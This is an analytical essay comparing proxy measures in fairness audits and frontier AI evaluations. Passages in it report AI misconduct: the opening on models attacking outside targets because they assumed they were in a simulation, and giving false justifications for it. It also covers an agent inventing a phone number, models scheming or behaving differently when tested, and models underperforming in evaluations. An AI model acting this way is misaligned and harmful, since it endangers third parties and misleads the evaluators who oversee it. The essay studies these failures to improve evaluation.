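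A model that realises its surroundings are simulated might attack because it thinks nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes gave this as a reason to proceed. Its judgement was unreliable. In one run it claimed that a string was fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, but the string did have 64. AISI had a similar problem working out what Mythos 5 believed during the July incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that when researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications on average than the other models tested, and that all the invalid justifications observed favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. The models may have believed these arguments, or produced them to justify what they were already going to do.

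OpenAI had reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls the model "stronger" than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". The company had simulated 54,218 tasks of the kind its staff give to its coding agent. OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

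Both findings can be correct, because GPT-6 Astra may be more careful in everyday programming and more likely to attack outsiders when it is stuck on a hacking challenge. OpenAI's sample is closer to what most users will encounter, while AISI's is closer to the conditions in which the July incidents happened. Anyone judging whether GPT-6 Astra respects limits in general has to decide how much weight to give each setting, because neither test can determine that.

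### Long tasks in the real world

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that evaluators should supplement benchmarks with a few long, messy tasks in real settings and study closely what happens. In their view, benchmarks can overstate or understate ability. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on, which can push scores above real ability. A capable agent can also fail because of an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a website's check that its visitors are human. In an open-world evaluation, a person can remove that obstacle and record the intervention.

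Kapoor and colleagues' first trial asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention when it forgot where it had stored some login details. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and almost all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. According to the logs, the agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A benchmark that recorded only whether the app was published would not have detected this, just as a flag check does not detect an attack on the wrong target.

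The method is well suited to finding out whether a model can do something at all, but poorly suited to estimating how often, because a model that succeeds one time in twenty will occasionally succeed on the first try. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that such trials are hard to repeat, cannot cleanly rank models and require experts to judge the results. Human help makes it unclear what the agent achieved by itself. The same task may also be easier a year later because someone has posted a solution online.

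To test hacking on real systems, an evaluator also needs permission from everyone whose systems the model might touch. Testers can avoid part of this problem by running real products in their own laboratories. OpenAI based its Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra partly on attacks against real browser and operating-system software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes tasks the firm gave the model on current commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. These tests replace invented flaws with real ones, but a product in a laboratory has no security team defending it. AISI said in April that it would also track how AI-assisted penetration tests, in which organisations agree to let testers attack them, perform on real systems.

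## Who chose the outcome in each case, and how a clean result followed

The table compares the six cases by the outcome that someone chose to measure.

| Case | Construct | Proxy | Who chose it, and why | Verdict | What another measure showed | Who found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk algorithm | Need for extra care | Next year's cost | Optum; cost is in many data sets and needs no cleaning | Equal costs at equal scores | Black patients were sicker at the same score | Obermeyer and colleagues, through a hospital |
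| Tax audits of EITC claimants | Unpaid tax | Credits wrongly claimed | The IRS; postal audits are cheap, and Congress wanted strict enforcement | High yield per dollar, with no use of race | Ranking by total under-reporting finds more tax and reverses the racial gap | Elzayn and colleagues, some of them at the IRS or Treasury |
| New York hiring tools | Fair selection of good workers | Impact ratio | The city; the sum needs two counts per group | Few published ratios below 0.8 | Nobody knows, because the law requires no data on job performance | Nobody, on performance; Gerchick and colleagues found faults in the data |
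| Biology questions | Help for a novice making a weapon | Multiple-choice scores | OpenAI; the questions existed and its laboratory tests were not ready | o1-preview could not enable novices | It matched experts on the most suitable test | Anyone who compared OpenAI's score with FutureHouse's expert score |
| Laboratory trial | Uplift for novices | Completing three core tasks | The research team; this was closest to the danger | No significant effect | People with models were ahead at 21 of 22 steps | The same team |
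| Hacking tests | Danger to real organisations | Flags and steps on practice networks | AISI and others; a program can score them | Able to attack weakly defended networks | Agents broke into real organisations, and flag checks missed violations | The victims, the developers, and Caldwell and colleagues |

The hacking evaluators were the only ones whose main verdict was a warning.

In four of the six cases, the people who chose the proxy already had data for a second measure. Optum had diagnoses in its insurance claims, the IRS had its random audits, the laboratory team had records of each step, and the hacking evaluators had logs of each run. A shortage of data therefore only partly explains the choice of proxies.

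### How a target variable gets chosen

Fairness researchers consider the choice of measured outcome part of problem formulation, which *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) defines as translating a real-world problem into a prediction task. For example, a bank that wants to know who is creditworthy might predict who will miss a payment.

The choice of target can create a disparity even if every later step is done well. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) made this argument about hiring, and *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) summarises it. The quality an employer looks for may be more common in one group than in another. The records may capture it less accurately for one group, as arrest records do with crime. Or the available data may predict it less well for one group. In the health-care case, the disparity came mainly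 from inaccurate records, because cost understated Black patients' needs. In the tax case, Black claimants made more of the mistakes the IRS was looking for, and its predictions were also worse for them.

Barocas and Selbst were particularly concerned about disparities that an employer could have avoided by choosing another target that served its business at least as well. The hospital data suggest this can happen, since a different label nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black while identifying avoidable costs almost as well.

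Passi and Barocas studied a data science team at a large American e-commerce company to see why people choose one target over another. One of them worked there for six months, and they drew on more than 50 interviews. They describe a project for a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells these "leads" to dealers. CarCorp wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying.

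The managers first decided that a good lead was a person whom a particular dealer would finance. To predict that, the team needed records of dealers' decisions, but few dealers shared them. CarCorp had credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, and market research suggested that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team decided to predict whether a person's score was above 500.

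The scores came as ranges, and many people were in the range from 476 to 525, where the models did little better than chance. Free tax data for each postal area did not help. The team could have bought better data but could not know beforehand whether the purchase would be worthwhile. It decided not to buy, and the company stopped the project two months later.

Each decision was reasonable, but together they took the team a long way from its original question. A credit score stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for a person's ability to get finance, which stood in for the quality of the lead. If each of these correlates 0.8 with the next, and they have no other connection, the correlation between the first and the last is

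$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51$$

A team that checks each step separately would see three strong correlations and might not notice how weak the whole chain is.

The two targets would also have treated borrowers differently. Matching people to dealers by past decisions would give most of them a chance with some dealer, but would repeat any prejudice in those decisions. A cut-off at 500 would exclude everyone below it, but might lead dealers to consider people they would once have ignored. Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which target is fairer. The team did not explicitly debate such questions, and CarCorp's customers were the dealers, so nobody on the project was responsible for representing borrowers.

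A client's goal can be the problem even when the proxy matches it perfectly. Passi and Barocas discuss American universities that predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A university can give one poor student a $20,000 scholarship, or divide the money among four richer students who will pay the rest of their fees. By one published estimate, dividing it brings in an extra $240,000 over four years. A more accurate forecast of how applicants respond to price would only help the university move aid away from students who need it.

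Under this division of labour, the choice of target often gets little scrutiny. According to *FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents an interactive tool for comparing targets, technical developers may take the target as given and concentrate on accuracy, while managers may not realise how it affects fairness. Passi and Barocas studied one company in detail, so their work shows how practical pressures shape a target but is weaker evidence of how common each pressure is. Frontier evaluators face at least some of the same pressures. OpenAI, for example, used LAB-Bench because its own laboratory tests were not ready.

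### Four routes to a clean certificate

An auditor can reuse the developer's own label, as the actuaries and both sides in the COMPAS dispute did. Passi and Barocas point out that if the test data contain the same wrong labels as the training data, nobody can use them to find out when a model is wrong. Training on the label also makes an algorithm more likely to pass, because the more closely its scores match the label, the less people with equal scores can differ on it. A clean audit may therefore show only that the developer was good at predicting the proxy.

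Regulators can also prescribe a measure that leaves out validity, as New York City did with the impact ratio. An honest, competent auditor and an employer who follows the rule exactly may never check whether the tool finds good workers. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, write that developers who aim for a ratio of four-fifths to comply with discrimination law have misunderstood the law. Courts have generally refused to treat the ratio as decisive. Raghavan and Kim also consider it a crude statistic that flags some harmless practices and misses some that need investigation. For example, if a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, which is above four-fifths even though the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

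In capability testing, evaluators can treat a failed test as proof of safety even when a dangerous model might fail it too, as with the cloning questions that o1-preview failed. Adding more tests can make the mistake more likely. If a dangerous model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of failing at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

An evaluator who takes comfort from any single failure will therefore often find one, even in a dangerous model.

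Finally, people can take a null result as evidence of no effect, even when a trial had as little power as the laboratory study of novices. Tests of a model's behaviour have the same problem. A model that breaks the rules in 3% of runs will produce 100 clean runs in a row about 5% of the time. In a hiring audit with only a handful of older or disabled applicants, the auditor may find no significant difference even when the tool treats them badly.

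### Where the analogy fails

In a fairness audit, a label can understate everyone's need by the same amount without causing bias between groups. In a capability evaluation, the same kind of error can clear a dangerous model. Suppose a model's true ability is *c*, the test understates every model's ability by *u*, and the danger threshold is *T*. The evaluator clears the model if

$$c - u < T, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad c < T + u$$

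Every model with an ability between *T* and *T + u* is then above the danger threshold but passes as safe. With a threshold of 60 and an understatement of 10 points, a model with a true ability of 65 would score 55. The test would still rank models correctly, because every score would be 10 points too low. A shared error can cancel out when a fairness auditor compares groups, but not when a capability evaluator compares a model with a fixed threshold.

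The error is also easier to discover in fairness audits than in dangerous-capability evaluations. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare scores with blood tests, and the IRS can examine a random sample of tax returns. Researchers cannot ethically give novices a model and see whether they produce a pathogen. Even if they could, evaluators have only a few dozen frontier models, too few to estimate reliably how scores relate to a rare disaster, whereas an auditor may have tens of thousands of patients to study. Hacking is an intermediate case, because evaluators can test real products and sometimes get permission to attack real organisations.

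People in the two fields also argue about different things. Almost everyone agrees that a model should not help someone make a biological weapon, so disputes over a biology score are mostly about what the score predicts, and better evidence could settle much of that disagreement. In the tax case, the IRS and its critics could agree on every number and still disagree about whether wrongly paid credits matter more than unpaid tax.

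Capability proxies can also overstate danger, as the multiple-choice format probably did for o1-preview. Fairness audits differ only partly in this respect, because an audit that uses cost as its outcome can also wrongly flag a fair algorithm as biased.

A company that sells a health-risk algorithm mostly benefits from making its forecasts as accurate as possible. A frontier developer may benefit from a low score on a dangerous-capability test, because a High rating requires safeguards that cost money and can delay a release. The developer can get a low score without falsifying anything, for example by giving the model few attempts or poor tools. Developers don't always act on this incentive. OpenAI rated its own model Critical for cybersecurity, and Anthropic restricted Claude Opus 4 without proof that it was dangerous.

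A model may also underperform in a test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that signatories of the EU's code of practice must use methods that minimise "model deception" during evaluation.

### Who chooses for frontier models now

Under its own framework, OpenAI chooses the danger thresholds and the proxies. Outside testers such as AISI and SecureBio choose some outcomes, but OpenAI decides how their findings affect its rating.

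In ordinary risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning and later compares the results with them. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe planning as the step that determines how to measure success and how much risk to accept. They conclude that new safety practices in frontier AI often do not fit established risk management frameworks and may undermine them. OpenAI's simulated laboratory project is an example of this difficulty, because the company had set no level of concern in advance.

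Illinois has gone further than other American states in requiring outside scrutiny. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

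The auditor's task is to check compliance. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, requires each developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its own danger thresholds. The auditor then reports whether the developer "has substantially complied" and recommends better ways to ensure compliance. A developer whose framework relied on a weak multiple-choice test could get a clean report by running that test and acting on the score as promised.

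Such an audit could still reveal that a company had skipped a test or ignored its own threshold. A company that substantially changes its framework must also publish a justification within 30 days. The engrossed text bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception might protect a developer who sincerely trusted a poor proxy.

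The text settles one part of the construct by defining catastrophic risk to exclude information that someone could get in substantially similar form without an AI model. This builds in a comparison with other sources, much as a study of uplift does, but the text does not prescribe how to measure the difference. New York City's hiring law does almost the reverse, fixing the measure without saying what a tool should be good at. Neither approach requires anyone outside the company to show that the measure reflects what matters.

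Penalties in Illinois are also small for companies of this size. Levi and colleagues give the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, or about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer just above the revenue limit.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives outsiders more to do. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signing the code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that companies that follow it comply with the EU's AI Act. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models. An outsider who runs a test is more likely to notice that it measures the wrong thing than one who only checks that the developer ran it.

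A developer is exempt from using external evaluators if it cannot appoint a qualified one, or if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the code. Similar safety depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. If the benchmark does not reflect how dangerous a model is, two models can have similar scores and pose different risks. The developer could then skip the outside testing that might have revealed the benchmark's flaw.

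The code also permits a version of the rule-out test. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) often requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the risk. This exception saves effort when a model is plainly too weak to be dangerous. But OpenAI's conclusion about o1-preview shows how easily a company can overestimate what a simple test rules out, so it matters a great deal who decides what counts as conclusive.

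The White House accord of September 2026 leaves developers more freedom. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), outside auditors will assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". The company itself decides what those controls are intended to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement names no common auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. If they agree on a poor measure, every signatory could pass an inadequate test.

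Some developers have asked for stronger rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. According to The Decoder, he called for qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model. Amodei compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) oversight of aircraft. The FAA sets safety standards that manufacturers must meet, so a similar agency for AI would have to decide what the tests should measure.

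In September 2026, Anthropic also promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators might see unpublished results and notice when a report omitted an important comparison. But even with full access to a company's tests, they will choose which outcome is measured only if the company lets them add their own tests and takes the results into account.

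### Should developers choose their own tests?

There are good reasons to let developers choose the measured outcome. They know their models best, can test versions that rarely refuse, and can change a test quickly when it stops being informative. A law written in 2024 might have required the multiple-choice form of LAB-Bench, which was close to saturation a year later. Changing that law could have taken longer than building a new test. A measure fixed by law would also give developers a clear target to train on, and scores could rise without anyone learning more about the danger.

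Another reason is secrecy. An attacker can learn from a detailed biology test which problems matter and how to solve them, and published questions can end up in a model's training data. If outsiders must approve every question, more people will see hazardous material. These serious concerns justify keeping the questions secret, but they don't justify withholding the whole argument from the score to the verdict. For example, OpenAI could have published the experts' score on ProtocolQA without helping anyone make a weapon.

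Outsiders can also see much of the rest through confidential review. The engrossed Illinois text lets developers require auditors to work on company premises, keep material confidential and accept limits on taking notes. A developer could let outsiders help choose the tests under the same conditions. Some outsiders are experts too, since SecureBio and AISI have both built difficult tests that companies use or cite.

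The best evidence for letting outsiders choose the measured outcome comes from tests of GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's coding tasks, the model seemed to respect limits better than its predecessor, but in AISI's hacking scenarios it attacked outside targets far more often than its predecessor did. An auditor who only checked that OpenAI had counted its own flags correctly would not have found this.

An independent party can still choose a poor measure. New York City did not sell hiring software and had no obvious reason to favor companies that did, yet it chose a measure on which a random-number generator will usually look fair. Outside evaluators may also depend on developers for access or future work, which gives them a reason to avoid tests whose results would displease developers. Letting outside evaluators choose the outcome removes the developer's most direct conflict of interest, but they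 would still have to show that the outcome tracks the danger.

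## How a proxy can be tested before it is relied on

No single test shows whether a measured outcome tracks what people care about. Researchers have proposed several partial tests, which differ in the resources they require and the mistakes they detect.

### Scoring the same system on several outcomes

The easiest method is to keep the system's scores, change the outcome they are compared with, and check whether the verdict changes. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) explains how an organisation can do this with its own algorithms. For each algorithm, someone writes down the ideal target (what it should predict to help with the decision) and the actual target (the variable it does predict). Finding the actual target can take some work. In the playbook's example, the head of a team that uses a cost algorithm says that it predicts risk, and the auditor has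 to read the vendor's promotional material to learn that it predicts spending.

The auditor then plots the ideal target against the algorithm's score, with a separate line for each group. If the lines differ, people from different groups with the same score have different needs. The auditor can repeat this with other measures of need, as the researchers did with blood tests for the cost algorithm. An organisation that finds bias can retrain the algorithm on a label closer to the ideal target, or stop using it.

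A person has to say what the right target is, because an algorithm with the wrong target can pass every automated check. Such checks can detect an algorithm that has the right target but measures it inaccurately for some groups, like the pulse oximeters that misread blood oxygen in Black patients.

The decision also affects which statistic to use. Emergency departments in the United States rank arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgement with a forecast of how many resources the patient will use. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a hospital that suspected the forecast was biased. They asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would not want to miss, then looked for signs of those conditions in the records. The index caught these conditions much more often in white patients than in Black patients. The researchers focused on missed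 cases because a first look at a healthy patient takes little time. In a care programme with few places, wrongly excluding or including a patient deprives someone who needs help, so they relied on calibration.

Several outcomes can still share the same flaw. Suppose each measure *j* understates a group's need by *u*, which all the measures have in common, plus an error of its own, *v*. The average of *J* measures then understates need by

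$$u + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} v_j$$

If the separate errors are unrelated and average zero, they tend to cancel out as the auditor adds measures, but *u* stays the same. In medical records, *u* could come from people who never see a doctor, because every measure misses them.

If nobody has recorded a patient's need, only new data can reveal it. One of Obermeyer and colleagues' partners wanted to find people with poorly controlled diabetes, but many patients had never had the blood test. The partner trained an algorithm on patients who had been tested, used it to identify untested patients at high risk, and planned to send them kits for testing at home. Collecting new data in this way costs more than reanalysing existing data.

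### Stating the claim first

How much evidence a proxy needs depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend first stating the claim, then asking whether it concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a set of exam questions, or a construct such as reasoning. Their example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The table shows what evidence three claims based on a high GPQA score would require, and how far the benchmark's own paper supports them.

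| Claim | What someone must show | Evidence in the GPQA paper |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences accurately | The questions cover the subjects, and the result holds for other question sets | Experts wrote the questions, but nobody compared the results with other science tests |
| The model answers scientific questions accurately in general | The score also predicts results on accepted tests of the same skill | It compares models with human experts, but not with results on real graduate exams |
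| The model can reason in general | The score also reflects reasoning and not something else | It does not separate reasoning from memorised knowledge |

The last claim needs three more kinds of evidence. The test should contain the parts of the construct (structural validity), agree with other tests of the same construct (convergent validity), and not simply follow tests of something different (discriminant validity). If GPQA scores rose and fell with scores on a test of memorised facts but not with scores on other tests of reasoning, the claim about reasoning would be doubtful.

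OpenAI's claim that o1-preview could not enable novices to make a weapon needed this demanding kind of evidence, because the claim depended on a construct, such as the ability to coach someone in a laboratory. Salaudeen and colleagues say that such evidence requires an account of how constructs relate to each other and to measurable results, and that AI research mostly lacks one. Developers can therefore use the Salaudeen framework to identify what evidence is missing, but often not to work out how to get it.

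They also advise decision-makers to set an acceptable level of risk before judging the evidence, to require independent replication when a mistake could do serious harm, and to publish their reasons. The same score might then be good enough for a puzzle game but not for medical triage.

When better evidence is unavailable, an evaluator can narrow the claim. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose a way to do this when a model may behave differently because its surroundings look like a test. They define the differential as

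$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

where *P* with subscript *T* is how often the model does something under test-like conditions, and *P* with subscript *D* is how often it does so under conditions like ordinary use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer wants to claim a rate of at most 10% in use. If other evidence suggests that scheming is 20 percentage points more common in use, the differential is −20 points and the real rate is 25%. The test result was below the limit, but the claim is false.

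Running more tests and averaging the results would not reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. One model might do something in every test and never in ordinary use, and another might do it half the time in both. Both models would average 50% over an equal mix of the two settings.

Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want auditors to rewrite test tasks to resemble ordinary use, check whether people can tell the two versions apart, and run the model on both. The auditor then removes cues that might reveal a test, one at a time, to see which ones change the model's behaviour. In the final report, the auditor prints the original claim next to the narrower one that the evidence supports. A claim that a model can do something usually still holds after these checks, because the model did it at least once. Rule-out tests depend on claims that a model rarely does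 something, and those may not hold.

Vishwarupe and colleagues applied the audit to work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which had trained models not to scheme. Covert behaviour became less common in tests, but it rose again when the OpenAI and Apollo researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being tested. This supports a narrower claim, that training reduced covert behaviour under test conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues were interpreting published results and did not run the models themselves. Some tasks exist only as tests, so they have no ordinary-use version to compare. The audit also checks only whether behaviour carries over from tests to use. A model might answer biology questions equally well in both settings, but its answers could still be a poor guide to whether it would help a novice in a laboratory.

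### Checking the proxy on similar safe tasks

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest first testing on harmless tasks whether a proxy predicts uplift. Researchers would describe each task with numbers for features such as how much expertise and biology it involves, what tools it needs and how easily others would detect it. They could then calculate how similar any two tasks are. A proxy would have to predict uplift on similar tasks before anyone used it to draw conclusions about less similar, dangerous ones.

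The suggested bar is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. R² compares a proxy's predictions with the simplest alternative, which is to predict the average for every task:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{predicted})^2}{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{average})^2}$$

Out-of-sample R² is 1 if every prediction is exactly right and 0 if the predictions are no better than always predicting the average. Researchers calculate it on tasks they did not use to fit the predictions, so they can't get a high value by fitting noise.

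An R² of 0.25 leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained, so the typical error is still 87% (the square root of 0.75) of what it would be without the proxy. Suppose uplift varies between tasks along a bell curve, and a task is dangerous if its uplift is more than one standard deviation above average. Without a proxy, a given task has about a 16% chance of being dangerous. With a proxy whose R² is 0.25, a task predicted to have average uplift still has about a 12% chance. With an R² of 0.81, that chance would be about 1%.

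The bar is therefore reasonable for deciding which proxies deserve more study, but too low for declaring a model safe. The paper's appendix sets an even lower bar, a minimum correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and on the target. For a straight-line prediction, that corresponds to an R² of about 0.06, which leaves the chance of danger in the example at 15%. Such a low minimum is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

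The appendix also works through an example in which the proxy is designing a way to make a harmless protein and the target is planning how to acquire biological materials that could be misused. Their similarity is 0.78, which the formula converts to an 88% chance that the proxy would meet the bar. But Vaccaro and colleagues assumed the numbers in the formula for illustration. With the same numbers, two tasks with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance, so researchers would have to estimate those numbers from real trials before using the formula.

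Testing a proxy directly would require trials that measure uplift on both the proxy and the target, which nobody can do when the target is making a weapon. Researchers can show that a proxy works for a range of harmless tasks, and that it works less well as the tasks become less similar to the proxy. They still have to assume that this pattern holds for the dangerous task, which may differ in ways that no harmless task can imitate, such as the need for secrecy.

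### Anchoring cheap tests to occasional trials

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence about AI and biological weapons by how convincing it is. Theoretical arguments rank lowest, followed by tests of the model alone, trials of people working in a laboratory, and real attacks or near misses. Even an attack might not be conclusive, because investigators would have to work out whether the attacker could have succeeded without AI.

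SecureBio compares tests of the model alone to the test-tube studies that precede drug trials. Developers can repeat these tests for every new model, but they are further from the outcome that matters. SecureBio proposes using occasional trials with human participants to find out which of these tests are worth repeating. Researchers would look at where participants failed or succeeded because of a model's advice, find or write test questions about the same problems, and check whether differences between models on those questions match differences in uplift. SecureBio calls measures that pass this check "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the immune responses that vaccine researchers measure to estimate how well a vaccine will protect people.

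The reanalysis of the DNA task in Active Site's laboratory trial took a first step by checking whether newer models repeated older models' mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical version, an equation that predicts uplift from several benchmark scores, but there are too few trials to fit it reliably. With uplift results for only four models, an equation with three benchmark scores and a constant can fit those results perfectly even if the benchmarks are unrelated to uplift.

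The uplift results are also noisy. In Vaccaro and colleagues' review of public studies, Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives an uplift of 2.1 for planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic's later report on Claude 4 gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an uplift of 1.5 on the same kind of task, so no benchmark could have predicted both results.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and often prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. Suppression was a proxy for survival, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it saved lives. The researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo. Results published in 1991 showed that encainide and flecainide more than doubled the death rate, even though they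 suppressed the extra beats. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

A simple equation shows how this can happen. Let *S* be the proxy and *Y* the outcome, and let Δ stand for the change that a treatment causes:

$$\Delta Y = b\,\Delta S + c$$

Here *b* is how much the outcome changes when the proxy changes, and *c* is the treatment's effect on the outcome by every other route. Doctors had inferred *b* from a correlation, which may have overstated it, because a badly damaged heart can cause both extra beats and death. They also could not infer *c* from the correlation, and these drugs themselves could cause fatal heart rhythms.

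A change to an AI model can alter its test score without altering how much it helps a novice, or the reverse. If a developer trains a model to give wrong answers to a certain style of biology question, its score falls, but the model may be just as good at coaching a novice. A new model that is much better at diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph may give more uplift without scoring any higher on a written test. A correlation between score and uplift across past models is therefore weak evidence about a model that differs from them in a new way.

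A trial that randomly assigns people to different models would be a better check, because it would show whether the model with the higher score helped people more. According to Luca Righetti's post for METR, adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are there. But telling two models apart takes many participants. If 15% of people succeed with one model and 25% with another, researchers need about 250 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and Active Site's whole trial had 153.

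Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend that researchers name in advance the smallest uplift that would worry them (fivefold, in their example), recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it, and claim safety only if the results exclude it. Active Site's trial excluded a fivefold uplift for its three core tasks, but it could not exclude a doubling, which could also matter.

Trials may be less expensive than people assume. Righetti puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. SecureBio says a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a trial large enough to be informative costs millions. Both have a stake in the comparison, since SecureBio builds benchmarks and Righetti helped run the trial. Rerunning a benchmark costs a fraction of building it, whereas a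 new trial needs new participants. Righetti replies that most biology benchmarks last only months before models outscore experts on them.

Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Setting up and running the trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models during the laboratory work alone. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. If each trial cost as much as the first, this would come to $3.8 million a year.

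The objection that models change faster than trials can run is weaker against this plan, because the trials would test the benchmarks as well as the models. As a reader commented on SecureBio's post, if one model gives dangerous uplift, a more capable successor presumably does too. But a finding of no uplift goes out of date as soon as models improve. Righetti accepts that the plan works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. The first condition is a problem for developers that have published a model's weights, because they cannot take them back.

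### Reporting enough for outsiders to judge

Outsiders can't apply these methods to a score unless they know how the developer got it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks. Under the standard, developers should report which threat a test concerns, how many questions it has, which version of the model was tested and with what safeguards, how certain the score is, and how human experts did. They should also report what result would have changed their conclusion, and whether anyone involved disagreed with it. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

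Several of the standard's criteria address weaknesses in OpenAI's case for o1-preview. One requires developers to include human scores in their own report, even if the benchmark's creators have already published them. OpenAI's system card would have failed this criterion for ProtocolQA because it left out the experts' score. For full marks, a developer must also state which scores would count as strong evidence that a capability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test.

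Some details could help an attacker or reveal a company's methods. A developer can withhold these without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes that body's statement. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies, and tried to limit the extra work for developers. This makes the standard easier to adopt, but it also means they mainly ask developers to describe the tests they already run, not to run better ones.

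The standard covers only the reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet it even if the tests are "highly flawed". They include a model answer in which a hypothetical developer treats a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test as strong evidence against a dangerous capability, reasoning that the test is probably much easier than real laboratory work. The developer set the threshold in advance, explained it and admitted that about 30% of the questions might not be relevant. These details help a reader, but the claim that the test is easier than the dangerous task is still only the developer's opinion.
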